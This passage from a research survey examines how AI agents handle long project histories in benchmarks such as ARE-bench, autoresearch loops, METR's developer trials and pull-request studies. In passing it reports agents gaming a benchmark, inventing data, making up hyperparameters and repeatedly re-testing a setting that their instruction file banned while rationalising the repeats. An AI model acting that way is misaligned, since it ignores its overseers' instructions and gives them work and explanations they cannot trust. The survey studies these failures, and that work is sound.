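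In the benchmarks above, the agent starts on a project it has not already worked on with anyone. For *ARE-bench*, Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) collected 75 tasks from researchers' own sessions with agents. They cut each session at a real request and restored the workspace to its state at that moment, including drafts, outdated versions and failed attempts. The tasks range from repairing training code to revising a paper, so not all of them involve machine learning.

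The new agent receives the request and a summary of the earlier decisions that still apply, but doesn't see the original conversation. The summary condenses an average of 36 messages from the researcher. An agent completes a task only if its work passes every item on a hidden checklist, which has an average of 15.6 items.

| Model | Tasks completed (%) | Average share of items passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
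| GPT-6.1 Sol | 66.2 | 92.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.9 | 90.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 39.6 | 89.3 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 37.8 | 85.5 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 30.7 | 86.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 28.0 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 25.8 | 79.7 |

GPT-6.1 Sol ran in Codex and the others in Claude Code, so the harness may account for some of its lead. Of GPT-6.1 Sol's 76 failed runs, 47 missed only one or two items. Its errors clustered in certain tasks. If each item had an independent 92.7% chance of passing, the model would have completed only about 31% of tasks.

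Lin and colleagues rescored the same work with different parts of the checklist to see which requirements agents missed. They started with requirements from the current request and general professional standards, then added those from earlier decisions or from the project's papers, code and results.

| Model | Current request and general standards (%) | With earlier decisions and project materials (%) | Full checklist (%) |
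|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 69.3 | 40.0 | 39.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 69.3 | 31.6 | 30.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 69.8 | 28.4 | 28.0 |

Part of the drop is automatic, because adding items to an all-or-nothing checklist can lower the score but never raise it. But the three models scored almost the same before the items were added and up to 12 points apart afterward. A benchmark that checked only the current request would not have shown this difference. Lin and colleagues give this breakdown for only three models, so it doesn't show how much the two strongest models lose.

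One example of such a failure comes from a repair task in which a researcher was rebuilding CylindFormer, a method for matching photographs to a three-dimensional scene. One part of the training loss stayed at zero, and each training step took about 28 seconds. The agent had to fix the code and resume training while following the method in the supplied paper.

In two separate attempts, the agent got training working again, with a nonzero loss and changing weights. One attempt passed all 20 checklist items, while the other passed 16 because it departed from the paper in how it aligned coordinates, labelled matching regions and calculated both parts of the loss.

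One of those errors involved a loss that pulls matching regions together until the distance between their vectors is 0.1, and pushes other regions apart until it is 1.4. The faulty repair used the squared distance but kept the same limits. Two non-matching regions at a distance of 1.2 should still move apart, but the square of 1.2 is 1.44, so the code didn't push them apart. Training would run normally with this mistake. Lin and colleagues didn't measure whether it made the final model less accurate.

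Across all seven models, tasks involving experiment design or execution were among the hardest. Setting up data and environments was the easiest, with an average success rate of 86.4%. ARE-bench supplies an environment with the required packages already installed, so this result doesn't contradict ResearchEnvBench.

The scores depend somewhat on which model grades the items. GLM-5.3 graded most of them, and Lin and colleagues compared two other judge models on a subset. Those two agreed on 92.8% of verdicts, but one failed 17.9% of items and the other 12.0%. A stricter judge could lower the all-or-nothing scores considerably. The ranking of the tested models changed little, and GPT-6.1 Sol came first under every judge.

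### Which failures come from context

None of these benchmarks sorts its failures by whether the material didn't fit in the context window, the agent didn't use it, the agent didn't find it, or nobody recorded it, but their results allow a partial sorting.

Lack of context space seems to explain few of the failures. In ARE-bench, the largest single input in a run averaged between about 105,000 and 143,000 tokens for the four models that Lin and colleagues compare in detail, including the two strongest. Codex's total in ResearchEnvBench was smaller still, averaging 48,000 tokens. The DeltaML-Bench results are less clear. Agents there used between 1 million and 16 million tokens per run on average, but these totals count text again each time a model rereads it, and they don't show how often a session exceeded the context window or what the harness then removed.

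There is better evidence that agents failed to use information they had. The instructions in ARE-bench average 1,677 characters, or roughly 400 tokens, and include the earlier decisions that still apply, so an agent that broke one of those decisions had been given it in a very short text. But other requirements came from files in the workspace, and the published scores combine both kinds. The scores also don't show whether an agent that departed from a paper's method read the relevant page and ignored it or never opened it.

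AgentHPOBench also tests how an agent uses evidence, since the agent has the records of its earlier runs. Its scores can't distinguish an agent that misread a log from one that understood it and made an unlucky guess.

It is harder to tell when an agent has failed to find material. In sapiens, the training code showed that the project needed the compiled operators, so the agents could have found this by tracing or running the code. Other benchmarks make searching easier. AgentHPOBench lists the settings an agent may change, and FML-bench provides suggested files to edit and the commands to run. Results on either benchmark are therefore weak evidence of how well an agent would find these in an unfamiliar project.

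The benchmarks provide the least evidence about knowledge that nobody recorded. The incomplete dependency lists in ResearchEnvBench are a mild example, because an agent could recover the missing information by experiment. ARE-bench deliberately excludes any requirement that a competent researcher couldn't infer from the available material. It does include some expectations that became clear only from the researcher's later feedback, and adding these lowered the three models' scores by less than one point.

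Many other failures had little to do with context. A model that understood every line of sapiens would still have to compile the operators correctly, and a larger context window wouldn't stop an agent from inventing data. In DeltaML-Bench, agents also lost time to slow training and failed installations. Moukpe and colleagues found repeated technical failures in 89% of the gaming runs, but they give no matching figure for runs without gaming, so the result doesn't show that the failures led to the gaming.

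### The size of the projects

The ARE-bench workspaces are small, with 41 files on average and only 18 in the CylindFormer project. Even if every file had 500 lines, an average workspace would have about 20,000 lines, or 160,000 to 410,000 tokens at the rates given earlier, which would fit in a million-token window.

Megatron-LM alone has half a million lines, about 25 times that estimate. There seems to be no public figure for the size of an AI laboratory's own research code, but a laboratory probably has much more code for preparing data, running evaluations and managing experiments. These benchmarks therefore can't measure how well agents follow a setting through a research codebase too big to read, or how they cope when several teams are changing it.

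The benchmarks also use little computing power. ResearchEnvBench uses a single machine with two GPUs, and ARE-bench provides at most four. DeltaML-Bench limits runs to 12 hours on one GPU, and Moukpe and colleagues note that this excludes training across several machines and experiments that take weeks. Some faults appear only at that scale, where an agent can't easily rerun the job to check a fix.

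Work could be easier in some respects inside a laboratory, where engineers probably maintain a shared environment that already works. That would prevent many of the failures in ResearchEnvBench. But the laboratory's experiment records would be much longer than those in these tests. In AgentHPOBench, an agent making its last choice has five earlier runs to consider, whereas a real project may have hundreds.

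## Agents working from long experiment histories

In 2026, several groups ran agents long enough to record hundreds of experiments. Agents in some projects repeated experiments that had already failed, while agents in others made more progress after discarding most of their history.

### The autoresearch loop

Much of this work builds on autoresearch, a small program that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in March 2026. One file holds instructions in plain English and another holds the training code. A third prepares the data, and the agent may not change it. The agent then repeats four steps:

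1. Read the instructions and the results so far, and choose a change to try, such as a higher learning rate.
2. Edit the training code and train a small language model for five minutes on one GPU.
3. Read the score, which measures how well the model predicts text it didn't train on.
4. Keep the change if the score improved, undo it if not, and start again.

Jabbarvaziri (2026) reports in *Remember, Don't Re-read* that the agent in Karpathy's first demonstration ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Most of such a project's record therefore describes changes that didn't help.

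Suppose each experiment adds 500 tokens to the record, enough for the change, the main settings, the score and a short note. After 700 experiments, the record has 700 × 500 = 350,000 tokens. But the model processes the record again every time it chooses an experiment. It reads 500 tokens after the first experiment, 1,000 after the second and so on, for a total of

500 × (1 + 2 + … + 700) = 500 × 700 × 701 / 2 ≈ 123 million tokens

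The agent reads the same total amount of text whether it continues one long conversation or starts a new one each time with the record pasted in. Doubling the number of experiments doubles the length of the record but roughly quadruples the total reading. The table gives the totals for shorter and longer entries. Its first and last rows use sizes from Jabbarvaziri's tests.

| Entry for each experiment | Record after 700 experiments (tokens) | Total read (tokens) |
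|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens (settings and scores) | 140,000 | 49 million |
| 500 tokens (with a short note) | 350,000 | 123 million |
| 3,000 tokens (with the full code) | 2.1 million | 736 million |

Only the record with the full code is too large for a million-token window, and even that would fit in a 10-million-token window such as Fern's.

The rereading is also fairly cheap. At GPT-6.2 Astra's price for cached input, 123 million tokens cost about $49, or $68 with the reported surcharge on long inputs. The agent gets the cached price only if its requests come less than 30 minutes apart, as they would with five-minute experiments. If every run took hours, the agent would pay the full price, nearly $1,400 in total. That is about $2 per experiment, usually far less than the cost of running multiple GPUs for several hours. For a project of this size, then, neither space nor price is much of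 an obstacle, and it matters more whether agents use the record well.

### Failures that agents repeated

Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, describe running such loops for twelve weeks on two parts of Amazon's book recommendation system. One part predicts which books a customer will buy next, and its experiments took 9 to 19 hours on several GPUs. The other sorts books into nested groups, and its experiments took 6 to 52 minutes on one GPU. The agents ran more than 220 experiments in all and greatly improved on the versions engineers had tuned by hand.

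While working on the grouping system, the agent tried training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) at least six times over several runs. Each time the model overfitted, matching its training data too closely to do well on new data. Yet the agent's instruction file contained the line "100 epochs causes overfitting—do not re-test." The agent justified the repeats by claiming that circumstances had changed.

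Chandran and colleagues give three causes for repeats like this: the context window can't hold the full history, nothing carries negative results from one run to the next, and agents tend to rationalise. The first two don't explain the 100-epoch case well. The ban was only about a dozen tokens long and was in a file that carries over between runs. The agent's excuse also suggests it knew about the earlier failures. It seems to have had the information and not acted on it, so a larger window would not have helped.

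There are two reasons for caution. The paper doesn't say when the team wrote the ban, and at least one of the tests must have come before it. Some of the repeats may also have been reasonable. During the project, the team moved to much more data and changed what the model learned from, and either change could affect how many epochs the model takes to overfit. The ban gave no conditions, so the agent couldn't tell whether it still applied.

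In the purchase system, the agent wasted about five experiments on configurations already recorded as failures. Each experiment took 9 to 19 hours, for a total of 45 to 95 hours on several GPUs. Limited context is a more plausible cause here, because the harness passed on only the most recent summaries word for word. The team also kept its notes in storage that outlasted each job. It reports that this made repeats less frequent but did not stop them, and gives no before-and-after counts.

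Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, saw similar problems when they asked agents to turn four machine learning ideas into finished papers. Three attempts failed, and a conference for research by AI systems accepted the fourth. The coding agent often made up hyperparameters instead of looking them up in the plan. It also called functions from early in the project with the wrong arguments. When it wrote the paper, it relied on recent files and left out the original idea, so the draft read like a list of experiments.

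Trehan and Chopra added a configuration file and had the agent write a log after every session. This helped, but as the logs grew, the number of files became a problem. Some errors involved information the agent already had. In one case, it installed an old version of a library although its instructions were to search for the latest one.

Memory problems probably didn't decide the outcomes, though. Trehan and Chopra list them among the main problems only for the attempt that succeeded. They attribute the three failures mostly to agents drifting towards simpler methods, falling back on habits from training and designing experiments badly. These observations come from four projects with 2025 models, and the paper doesn't report how often each problem occurred.

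### Ways to condense the history

A harness can give the agent a shorter version of its history. Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, compared several ways of doing this with everything else held fixed. Their agents made 100 attempts at each of 10 machine learning contests from the website Kaggle, and 50 attempts at each of 50 tasks that involved speeding up GPU code. The prompt could hold at most 32,000 tokens. The harness handled earlier attempts in one of three ways:

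- Truncation keeps the latest attempts in full and drops the rest.
- A running summary merges the older attempts into one text and keeps the latest in full, much like compaction in coding agents.
- Folding keeps a short digest of every attempt, and the agent can open the full record of any it chooses.

Contest scores run from 0 for a submission no better than chance to 100 for gold medal level. The GPU scores measure how many times faster the code ran than the standard version.

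| Task | Model | Truncation | Running summary | Folding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contests | gpt-oss-120b | 70.5 | 71.6 | 76.1 |
| Contests | GPT-6 Luna | 86.1 | 86.4 | 89.7 |
| Contests | GPT-6 Sol | 93.2 | 91.6 | 94.7 |
| GPU code | gpt-oss-120b | 1.17 | 1.16 | 1.29 |
| GPU code | GPT-6 Luna | 1.46 | 1.47 | 1.74 |
| GPU code | GPT-6 Sol | 2.16 | 2.20 | 2.34 |

Folding did best in every row, with an average gain of 8.6% over truncation. The running summary gained only 0.3%. With folding, the prompt covered 42 past attempts on average, compared with 6.2 for truncation. It was also shorter, at about 12,100 tokens compared with 18,400. The running summary was just as short, so folding's benefit must come from keeping the attempts separate rather than from saving space.

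These results show how to make the best use of a small prompt. A full attempt took roughly 3,000 tokens, so all 100 attempts at a contest would total about 300,000 and fit in a million-token window, an option Tam and colleagues didn't test. A history made of digests still grows, and at just under 300 tokens each, about 110 digests would fill the 32,000-token prompt.

The agents also wrote general lessons for themselves as they worked. Deleting any lesson that an agent had ignored for five attempts in a row raised scores by 4.1% on average. For gpt-oss-120b on the contests, this left 31 lessons at the end instead of 312. Keeping a trace of every attempt can therefore help, and so can pruning the lessons drawn from those attempts.

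Jabbarvaziri instead has a program store the history and give the model only a structured summary, with the best result, the last five experiments and notes on what has worked or failed. The model can request older results through a tool. Jabbarvaziri compared this with rereading the full history on two small tasks, tuning a classifier over 15 experiments and speeding up a slow Python function over 40, with three runs of each. Quality was about the same with either method, but the summary used 90% fewer tokens on the classifier and 52% fewer on the function.

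The 90% figure looks too high because it implies an average of 88 input tokens per experiment, while five recent experiments at about 200 tokens each should take around 1,000. The count probably leaves out part of the input. The 52% saving is more believable. Neither task ran long enough to show what happens when the agent needs something from several hundred experiments ago.

In *Deep Researcher Agent*, Zhang (2026) goes furthest and limits the agent's memory to 5,000 characters, or about 1,500 tokens. Up to 3,000 of those are a fixed project brief written by a person. The rest holds the agent's last 15 decisions and a log of important results, which drops its oldest entry when it gets too long. Zhang's example of a result is about 60 characters long, so the log has room for around 20. The agents ran two to four experiments a day, so if each involved one decision, the list of decisions would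 go back four to eight days. A failure from last month would no longer be in memory unless someone had added it to the brief.

Zhang reports more than 500 cycles across four projects in a little over 30 days, and a 52% improvement in the best project after more than 200 experiments. This shows that an agent can keep working for a month with very little memory. Zhang didn't compare this agent with one that had more memory, or count how often it repeated itself.

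The next table applies each method to the example of 700 experiments at 500 tokens each, assuming a digest is a tenth as long as the full entry, roughly the ratio in Tam and colleagues' tests.

| Method | Tokens of history read | What the agent can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 123 million | Anything it overlooks |
| Folding | 12 million, plus any records it opens | Details in records it doesn't open |
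| Last five experiments | 1.7 million, plus notes | Older results it doesn't ask for |
| Memory of 1,500 tokens | About 1 million | Nearly everything older than a week or so |

### Starting again from the best result

All the methods above assume that more history would help an agent if it could take it in. Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, found that history can also hold agents back. They gave the same budget to one agent, to four agents working separately, and to a team of four that could see each other's solutions. Three times, the team discarded every conversation and every solution except the best one, and all four agents started afresh from that solution.

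The four tasks were a programming contest about drawing rectangles, a puzzle about moving through a grid, code optimization for a simulated processor, and Karpathy's task of improving a five-minute training run. All the agents used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The table gives the average best result over three runs.

| Task | One agent | Four separate agents | Team with forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle contest, score in thousands (higher is better) | 795 | 964 | 1,103 |
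| Grid puzzle, score (higher is better) | 64.0 | 70.2 | 80.8 |
| Processor code, clock cycles (lower is better) | 1,426 | 1,220 | 1,097 |
| Language model training, bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.961 |

Unlike the separate agents, the team both shared solutions and forgot. To isolate the effect of forgetting, Tan and colleagues took runs of the rectangle contest that had stopped improving and continued each for 30 more attempts per agent, either with its history or with only the best solution.

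| Agents | Gain with history (%) | Gain after forgetting (%) | Cost with history | Cost after forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.6 | 4.5 | $6.66 | $3.44 |
| Four separate | 1.9 | 7.0 | $27.51 | $13.97 |
| Team of four | 1.4 | 9.2 | $24.67 | $15.32 |

Forgetting led to larger gains at little more than half the cost. This is good evidence that the history was hurting the agents' performance on this task, although each figure is an average of only three repeats and the team's gains after forgetting varied widely.

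The agents' behaviour suggests why. As their conversations grew, they made smaller changes and reasoned less before each one. Over the first ten attempts after the split, the typical edit was 40 lines for agents that had forgotten and 6 lines for those that had not. On the processor task, single agents ended 532 of 763 turns without proposing anything, and those turns used two-thirds of the money. In nearly all of them, the agent said it could make no further progress. One agent wrote that it had reached "the practical limit of this machine configuration" at 1,710 cycles, but it later reached 1,644, and the best team reached 1,077.

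*Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026) discarded less. At set points, its harness made four copies of an agent with all its files but an empty conversation, let each copy work for a while, and continued with the most successful. Across 13 tasks, this method scored 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.47 for one continuous run and 0.54 for the best of four separate runs with the same total budget.

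On 11 of the tasks, Cai and colleagues also tested the two parts of the method separately. Clearing the conversation raised the score from 0.45 to 0.55, making copies without clearing it raised the score to 0.57, and doing both raised it to 0.71. Agents whose harness regularly compacted their conversations into summaries still kept to the same few ideas. Clearing the conversation didn't always work either. On one packing puzzle, three of the four fresh copies carried on much as before, and the fourth found a new approach. On a code-breaking task, a single continuous run did better on average than the new method.

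### When history helps and when it narrows the search

Agents repeat mistakes when they have too little usable history, and can stop looking for new ideas when they have too much. The evidence for these two problems comes mostly from different kinds of work. The repeats that wasted the most time were in Amazon's systems, where one experiment could take most of a day. The evidence that forgetting helps comes largely from puzzles and short programs with an automatic score, where a wasted attempt uses little time or computing. An agent that repeats three known failures after a restart would lose 15 minutes if each experiment took five minutes, but 42 hours on several GPUs if each took 14 hours, the middle of the range for Amazon's purchase system.

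The best solution also preserves more knowledge in some tasks than in others. A fast program contains the tricks that made it fast, but a working training configuration does not show which nearby settings fail, such as the learning rate at which the colleague's run diverged in the invented case.

Tam and colleagues' agents wrote faster GPU code when they could see more past attempts, while Tan and colleagues' agents wrote faster code for a simulated processor when they could see fewer, so the kind of task can't fully explain the difference. The form of the history may matter more than the amount. Tam and colleagues' harness built a new prompt for each attempt, with a short summary of every earlier attempt. Tan and colleagues' continuing agents kept their whole conversations, including their own arguments that no further progress was possible. A list of results could help an agent even if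 rereading such arguments discourages it.

Cai and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since their agents improved after losing the conversation but keeping the files. Tan and colleagues discarded both, so their experiment can't show whether losing the record of results helped. They also don't report how often the fresh agents repeated earlier failures.

Some evidence suggests that results alone can narrow a search. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) describes a test that removed past results from an agent's prompt but let the agent analyse them with a statistical tool. The agent then explored more widely, and the effect on its score differed greatly between datasets. Including past results in the prompt may help when the best next experiment is close to an earlier one, and hurt when it isn't.

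Narrowing also occurs in machine learning research. Forgetting improved results on Karpathy's training task, but by only about 2%. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) is a case study of an agent that ran hundreds of experiments over several weeks. The study also reports plateaus, attachment to earlier ideas and extra caution after failures.

Amazon's team used a second agent to redirect the first without erasing anything. The second agent stepped in only when the best score had risen by less than 8% over five experiments, and it suggested a different direction in a few sentences. After one such suggestion, the share of customers' next purchases that appeared among the system's top six recommendations rose from 5.48% to 5.98% within three experiments. The team didn't run a comparison without the suggestion, so some of the gain might have come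 anyway.

For long training projects, keeping a lasting record of results while regularly starting new conversations seems most promising. A direct test would run the same project under three conditions, keeping both the results and the conversation, only the results, or neither. It would measure repeated failures as well as progress. None of these studies ran such a test on training runs that take hours or days.

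### What to record about a failed run

A lasting record is useful only if a new agent can tell which failures still matter. *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (Wang, 2026) proposes a standard form for recording failures. After each failed attempt, a separate agent reads the code and output and writes down what the first agent tried, what happened, what kind of failure it was, how widely it applies, why it happened and what to try instead. Before the next experiment, the working agent has to accept or reject each record and give a reason.

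Such a record for the colleague's diverged run might look like this. Most of the details are invented for illustration, and the last two rows are additions to Wang's form.

| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| What the colleague tried | Learning rate of 0.00025 at step 31,000, with the code version, data version, batch size and random seed |
| What happened | Loss rose from 2.3 to 7.8 within 400 steps and did not recover |
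| Kind of failure | Unstable training, not a software fault |
| How widely it applies | One run at one batch size |
| Likely cause | Warmup too short (not confirmed) |
| What to try instead | A longer warmup, or a rate below 0.0002 |
| When to try again | After a change of batch size or optimizer |
| Evidence | Location of the log and the last good checkpoint |

A long log mixes very different kinds of failure, and an agent reading it needs to tell them apart. *Camyla* (2026), which describes a system for research on medical images, gives the examples of a simple syntax error and a conclusion that a whole line of research won't work. A new agent should fix the syntax error and carry on, but it may need to abandon the line of research.

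Amazon's 100-epoch ban did not specify the range of conditions under which it applied. In one of Wang's cases, on equations for interacting waves, the agents had found a level of artificial smoothing that was safe for gentle waves but 13 orders of magnitude too weak for steep ones. Without the condition that the waves be gentle, that finding would have misled the next agent.

Wang tested the records on 38 scientific programming tasks. Agents solved 12 on the first attempt and 12 when they tried again with no record. With one record of the failed attempt, they solved 14. Agents that saw the full code and output of their failures over three rounds solved 17, and agents with a single record of three failed rounds solved 18. But the agents that solved 18 also had an extra attempt, and their process used nearly twice as many tokens in total, so the one-task difference is weak evidence that the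 record helped more than the full code and output.

The result was clearer for the wave equations, though there were only three new problems. Agents solved none of them without records, one with records of successes, and all three with records of failures. Wang did not test whether having to accept or reject each record would stop an agent from making the kind of excuses Amazon's agent made, and an agent could still reject a sound warning for a bad reason.

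A record can also be wrong. Suppose the colleague's run diverged because of a faulty GPU, but the record lists the learning rate as the cause. Every later agent that follows the record will avoid a range of settings that may work well. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, warns that one bad finding can affect dozens of later experiments. It discusses two research systems that store failed directions and notes the lack of reported results on how well either recovers from a false entry. To correct a false entry, an engineer needs the original evidence and a list of the later decisions that relied on the entry.

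## Evidence from working developers and AI laboratories

An engineer who has worked on a project for years remembers much of its history and can often tell, without looking it up, whether an old failure still matters. Studies of developers at work give some idea of how much this knowledge helps and how well AI tools work without it.

### METR's trial in familiar repositories

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran the best-known experiment, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers to complete 246 tasks in open-source projects they regularly worked on. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits (recorded changes) to it. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, or about 9 to 22 million tokens at the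 rates used earlier.

Each developer listed real bug fixes and features they wanted to work on, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task. Fixing the list first meant that AI couldn't influence which tasks the developers chose. When they could use AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They were also free to ignore it. The measure was

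change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

and it included time spent on corrections that reviewers asked for.

The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected to take 24% less time, and after the study they still believed AI had cut their time by 20%. Economists had predicted a 39% reduction, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

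Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. Two were developers' excessive expectations of the tools and the tools' unreliability. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. The other three were the developers' familiarity with the project, the project's size and complexity, and unwritten knowledge about it.

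The evidence for familiarity is the best of the three, because AI slowed the developers more on tasks they knew well. One developer who had never worked with Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone commits a change) thought AI had saved him three hours. Another said that in a specialised part of the code he maintained, "there is no way agent mode can do better than me."

But this doesn't show that the AI did worse work on familiar tasks. Suppose fixing a certain bug with an agent takes 40 minutes, including checking its work. An engineer who already knows where the fault is could fix it alone in 20 minutes, while a newcomer would need three hours. The agent doubles the first engineer's time and cuts the newcomer's by 78%, although it does the same work for both. The slowdown in METR's trial therefore depends partly on how fast the developers were without help.

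The evidence on codebase size is weaker. Developers described the AI making stray edits in large files and adding errors during a large refactor. Becker and colleagues also point to earlier experiments in which AI sped people up on small, new projects. Those experiments used different people and simpler tasks, such as writing a basic web server, so size may not explain the difference.

Two developers described problems that arise when AI lacks unwritten knowledge about a project. One said that AI often behaved like a new contributor and put its edits in the wrong place. The other said that the model lacks developers' knowledge of the data their code will handle. He might know that a strange-looking line has to stay because some old data depends on it, and he found this kind of knowledge very hard to give the model. The colleague's warning about the diverged run in the invented example is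 also unwritten knowledge.

These five explanations overlap, since developers who know a large, old project well also tend to know a lot about it that isn't written down. Becker and colleagues warn that they had too few tasks to draw firm conclusions from subgroups. For example, the only developer initially thought to have more than 50 hours of experience in Cursor seemed to work faster with AI, but a second developer later said that he also had that much experience. Including his tasks reduced the apparent gain from about 25% to roughly zero.

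### The follow-up with newer tools

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. By then, many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The results in METR (2026) suggest that AI had begun to save time, although the confidence intervals for both groups include zero.

| Developers | Change in time with AI (%) | Confidence interval (%) |
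|---|---|---|
| First study | +19 | +2 to +39 |
| Original developers in the second study | −18 | −38 to +9 |
| New developers in the second study | −4 | −15 to +9 |

METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably contributed. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

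One developer admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20. Suppose a developer has one task like that and nine others that each take 2 hours alone and 1.8 hours with AI. All ten tasks take 38 hours alone and 18.2 hours with AI, a saving of 52%. If the developer submits only the nine small tasks, the experiment measures a saving of 10%.

Time was also hard to measure because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running. METR believes AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

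The second experiment doesn't support the simple claim that AI helps less in bigger projects. METR recruited the new developers from a wider range of projects, including smaller and less mature ones. If size were the main problem, these developers should have saved more time than the original group, but their estimated saving was smaller. The intervals overlap so much that the difference could easily be chance, and the two groups may have withheld different kinds of tasks from the experiment. Still, the original developers went from a 19% slowdown to an estimated 18% saving, and their projects probably didn't shrink. If much of that change is real, better tools and more practice with them overcame much of the original problem.

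### What pull requests show about repositories

Developers and agents usually propose changes through pull requests, which maintainers or automatic rules merge or close. Many pull requests are public, so researchers can compare projects without asking anyone to stop using AI.

Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, studied how long pull requests by five coding agents took to be merged or closed. The analysis separates two kinds of variation. If one repository resolves three pull requests after 1, 2 and 4 hours, and another resolves three after 20, 40 and 80 hours, most of the variation is between the repositories. The share is

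between-repository variance / (between-repository variance + within-repository variance)

with time on a logarithmic scale. In 392 repositories, this share was 0.39, or about two-fifths. That was after accounting for the size of the change, the agent, and features of the repository such as its age and the size of its code. So whatever makes a pull request wait longer in one project than in another, much of it isn't codebase size.

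Russo then compared agent and human pull requests in 280 of the same repositories. The repository made a large difference to how long both kinds took, and a somewhat larger difference for those by agents. The variance between repositories was 1.76 times as large for agents (95% confidence interval 1.41 to 2.18). Where waits run to several hours, agents' pull requests typically take about 2.8 times as long in a repository one standard deviation slower than average, and people's take about 2.2 times as long.

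The extra variation for agents might come from projects whose code is hard for agents to understand, but it could also come from how maintainers treat agents' work. Some projects may merge it almost automatically while others review it with suspicion. In the wider data set, 57.7% of merged agent pull requests went through within six minutes, which leaves little time for review. Resolution time is therefore a poor measure of whether an agent understood the project. The data also end in July 2025, before most of the agents discussed in earlier sections.

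Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, comes closer to measuring missing context by looking at what reviewers write. In one example, an agent changed documentation about evaluating data, and a reviewer recommended a function that already existed in a file the agent hadn't touched. Farrag wrote a program to find comments that, like this one, name something in the repository outside the change. A larger repository has more names that a comment might match by accident, so Farrag also estimated how many matches to expect by chance for repositories of each size.

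Of 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests, 6.5% referred to something outside the change. The odds that a comment did so were 1.35 times as high for each tenfold increase in the repository's number of code files (interval 1.15 to 1.59), which would raise a 6.5% share to about 8.6%. Most of the rise was between small and mid-sized repositories, and the estimates for those with more than about 3,000 code files are imprecise. The program used to detect these references missed many of them, so the true shares are probably higher.

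Human pull requests in 1,845 of the same repositories showed a similar rise. Agents received slightly more of these comments, but the difference was just within the range Farrag had decided in advance to treat as negligible. This weakens the case that size is a problem only for AI, since people also overlook existing code in big projects and reviewers have to point them to it. Some of the drop in performance that benchmarks find in larger repositories may also reflect difficulties that a human newcomer would share.

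However, the comparison doesn't fully separate the work of agents from the work of people. Developers who know the project often launch the agents and may supply missing context before the pull request appears. Some of the human pull requests may also contain unlabelled AI-written code. Both would make agents and people look more alike than they are.

The things these reviewers name are already in the repository, so an agent could in principle find them. A reviewer's reason for preferring one function over another may not be written down until the reviewer puts it in a comment, where a later agent can search for it.

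### The Bun port

Current agents can make very large changes to a codebase under the right conditions. In July 2026, one engineer directed about 50 agent workflows that moved 535,496 lines of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Anthropic has owned Bun since December 2025 and sells coding agents, so it had an interest in the port's success.

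At 8 to 20 tokens a line, the code came to between 4 and 11 million tokens, several times what a million-token window holds. But no single workflow needed all of it. If the port were divided evenly among 50 workflows, each would handle about 10,700 lines, or 86,000 to 214,000 tokens. The real division was probably less even, and the workflows also had to read code they weren't translating. Still, the calculation shows how a project too large for one window can be split into pieces that fit.

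In RepoMod-Bench, by contrast, agents mostly failed to translate large projects and usually stopped early. The Bun port had newer models, far more time and an engineer who could restart a workflow that stopped early or redirect it. One project isn't enough to tell which of these mattered most.

Several features of the task made it suitable for agents. The old program specified what the new one had to do, so the agents didn't need to know the reason for each decision in it. If a strange-looking line existed to handle old data, an agent could translate the line without knowing about the data. The existing tests could check the new program's behaviour, and most of them didn't need translating because they are JavaScript or TypeScript programs that Bun runs. Rust's compiler also catches many mistakes before the program runs. An agent could therefore learn of an error within minutes and try again.

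Passing tests doesn't prove the port is free of errors, because tests cover only the behaviour that someone thought to check. A line count is also a poor measure of achievement, since translation reproduces much of the old structure. But the port is good evidence that size alone doesn't prevent agents from changing half a million lines of code.

Some machine learning engineering work has the same features. A team that moves a model from one training library to another can feed both versions the same data and compare their outputs layer by layer. If the outputs first differ at layer 12, the fault is probably there. Agents should be able to do this kind of work even in a large codebase.

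Research usually has no old version to copy. When an engineer doubles the length of a training run, no existing program gives the correct loss at step 150,000. She has to judge whether the new run is going well by comparing it with earlier runs, which may have used different data or a different batch size. A check can take days, and two runs can differ by chance. The reasons behind past decisions also matter more, because the engineer is deciding what to change. An agent could translate the scheduler perfectly without the colleague's warning, but it would need that warning to choose a safe learning rate.

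### What the laboratories report

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures on how much of their own work AI does. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September, it reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work Claude led, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26% figure.

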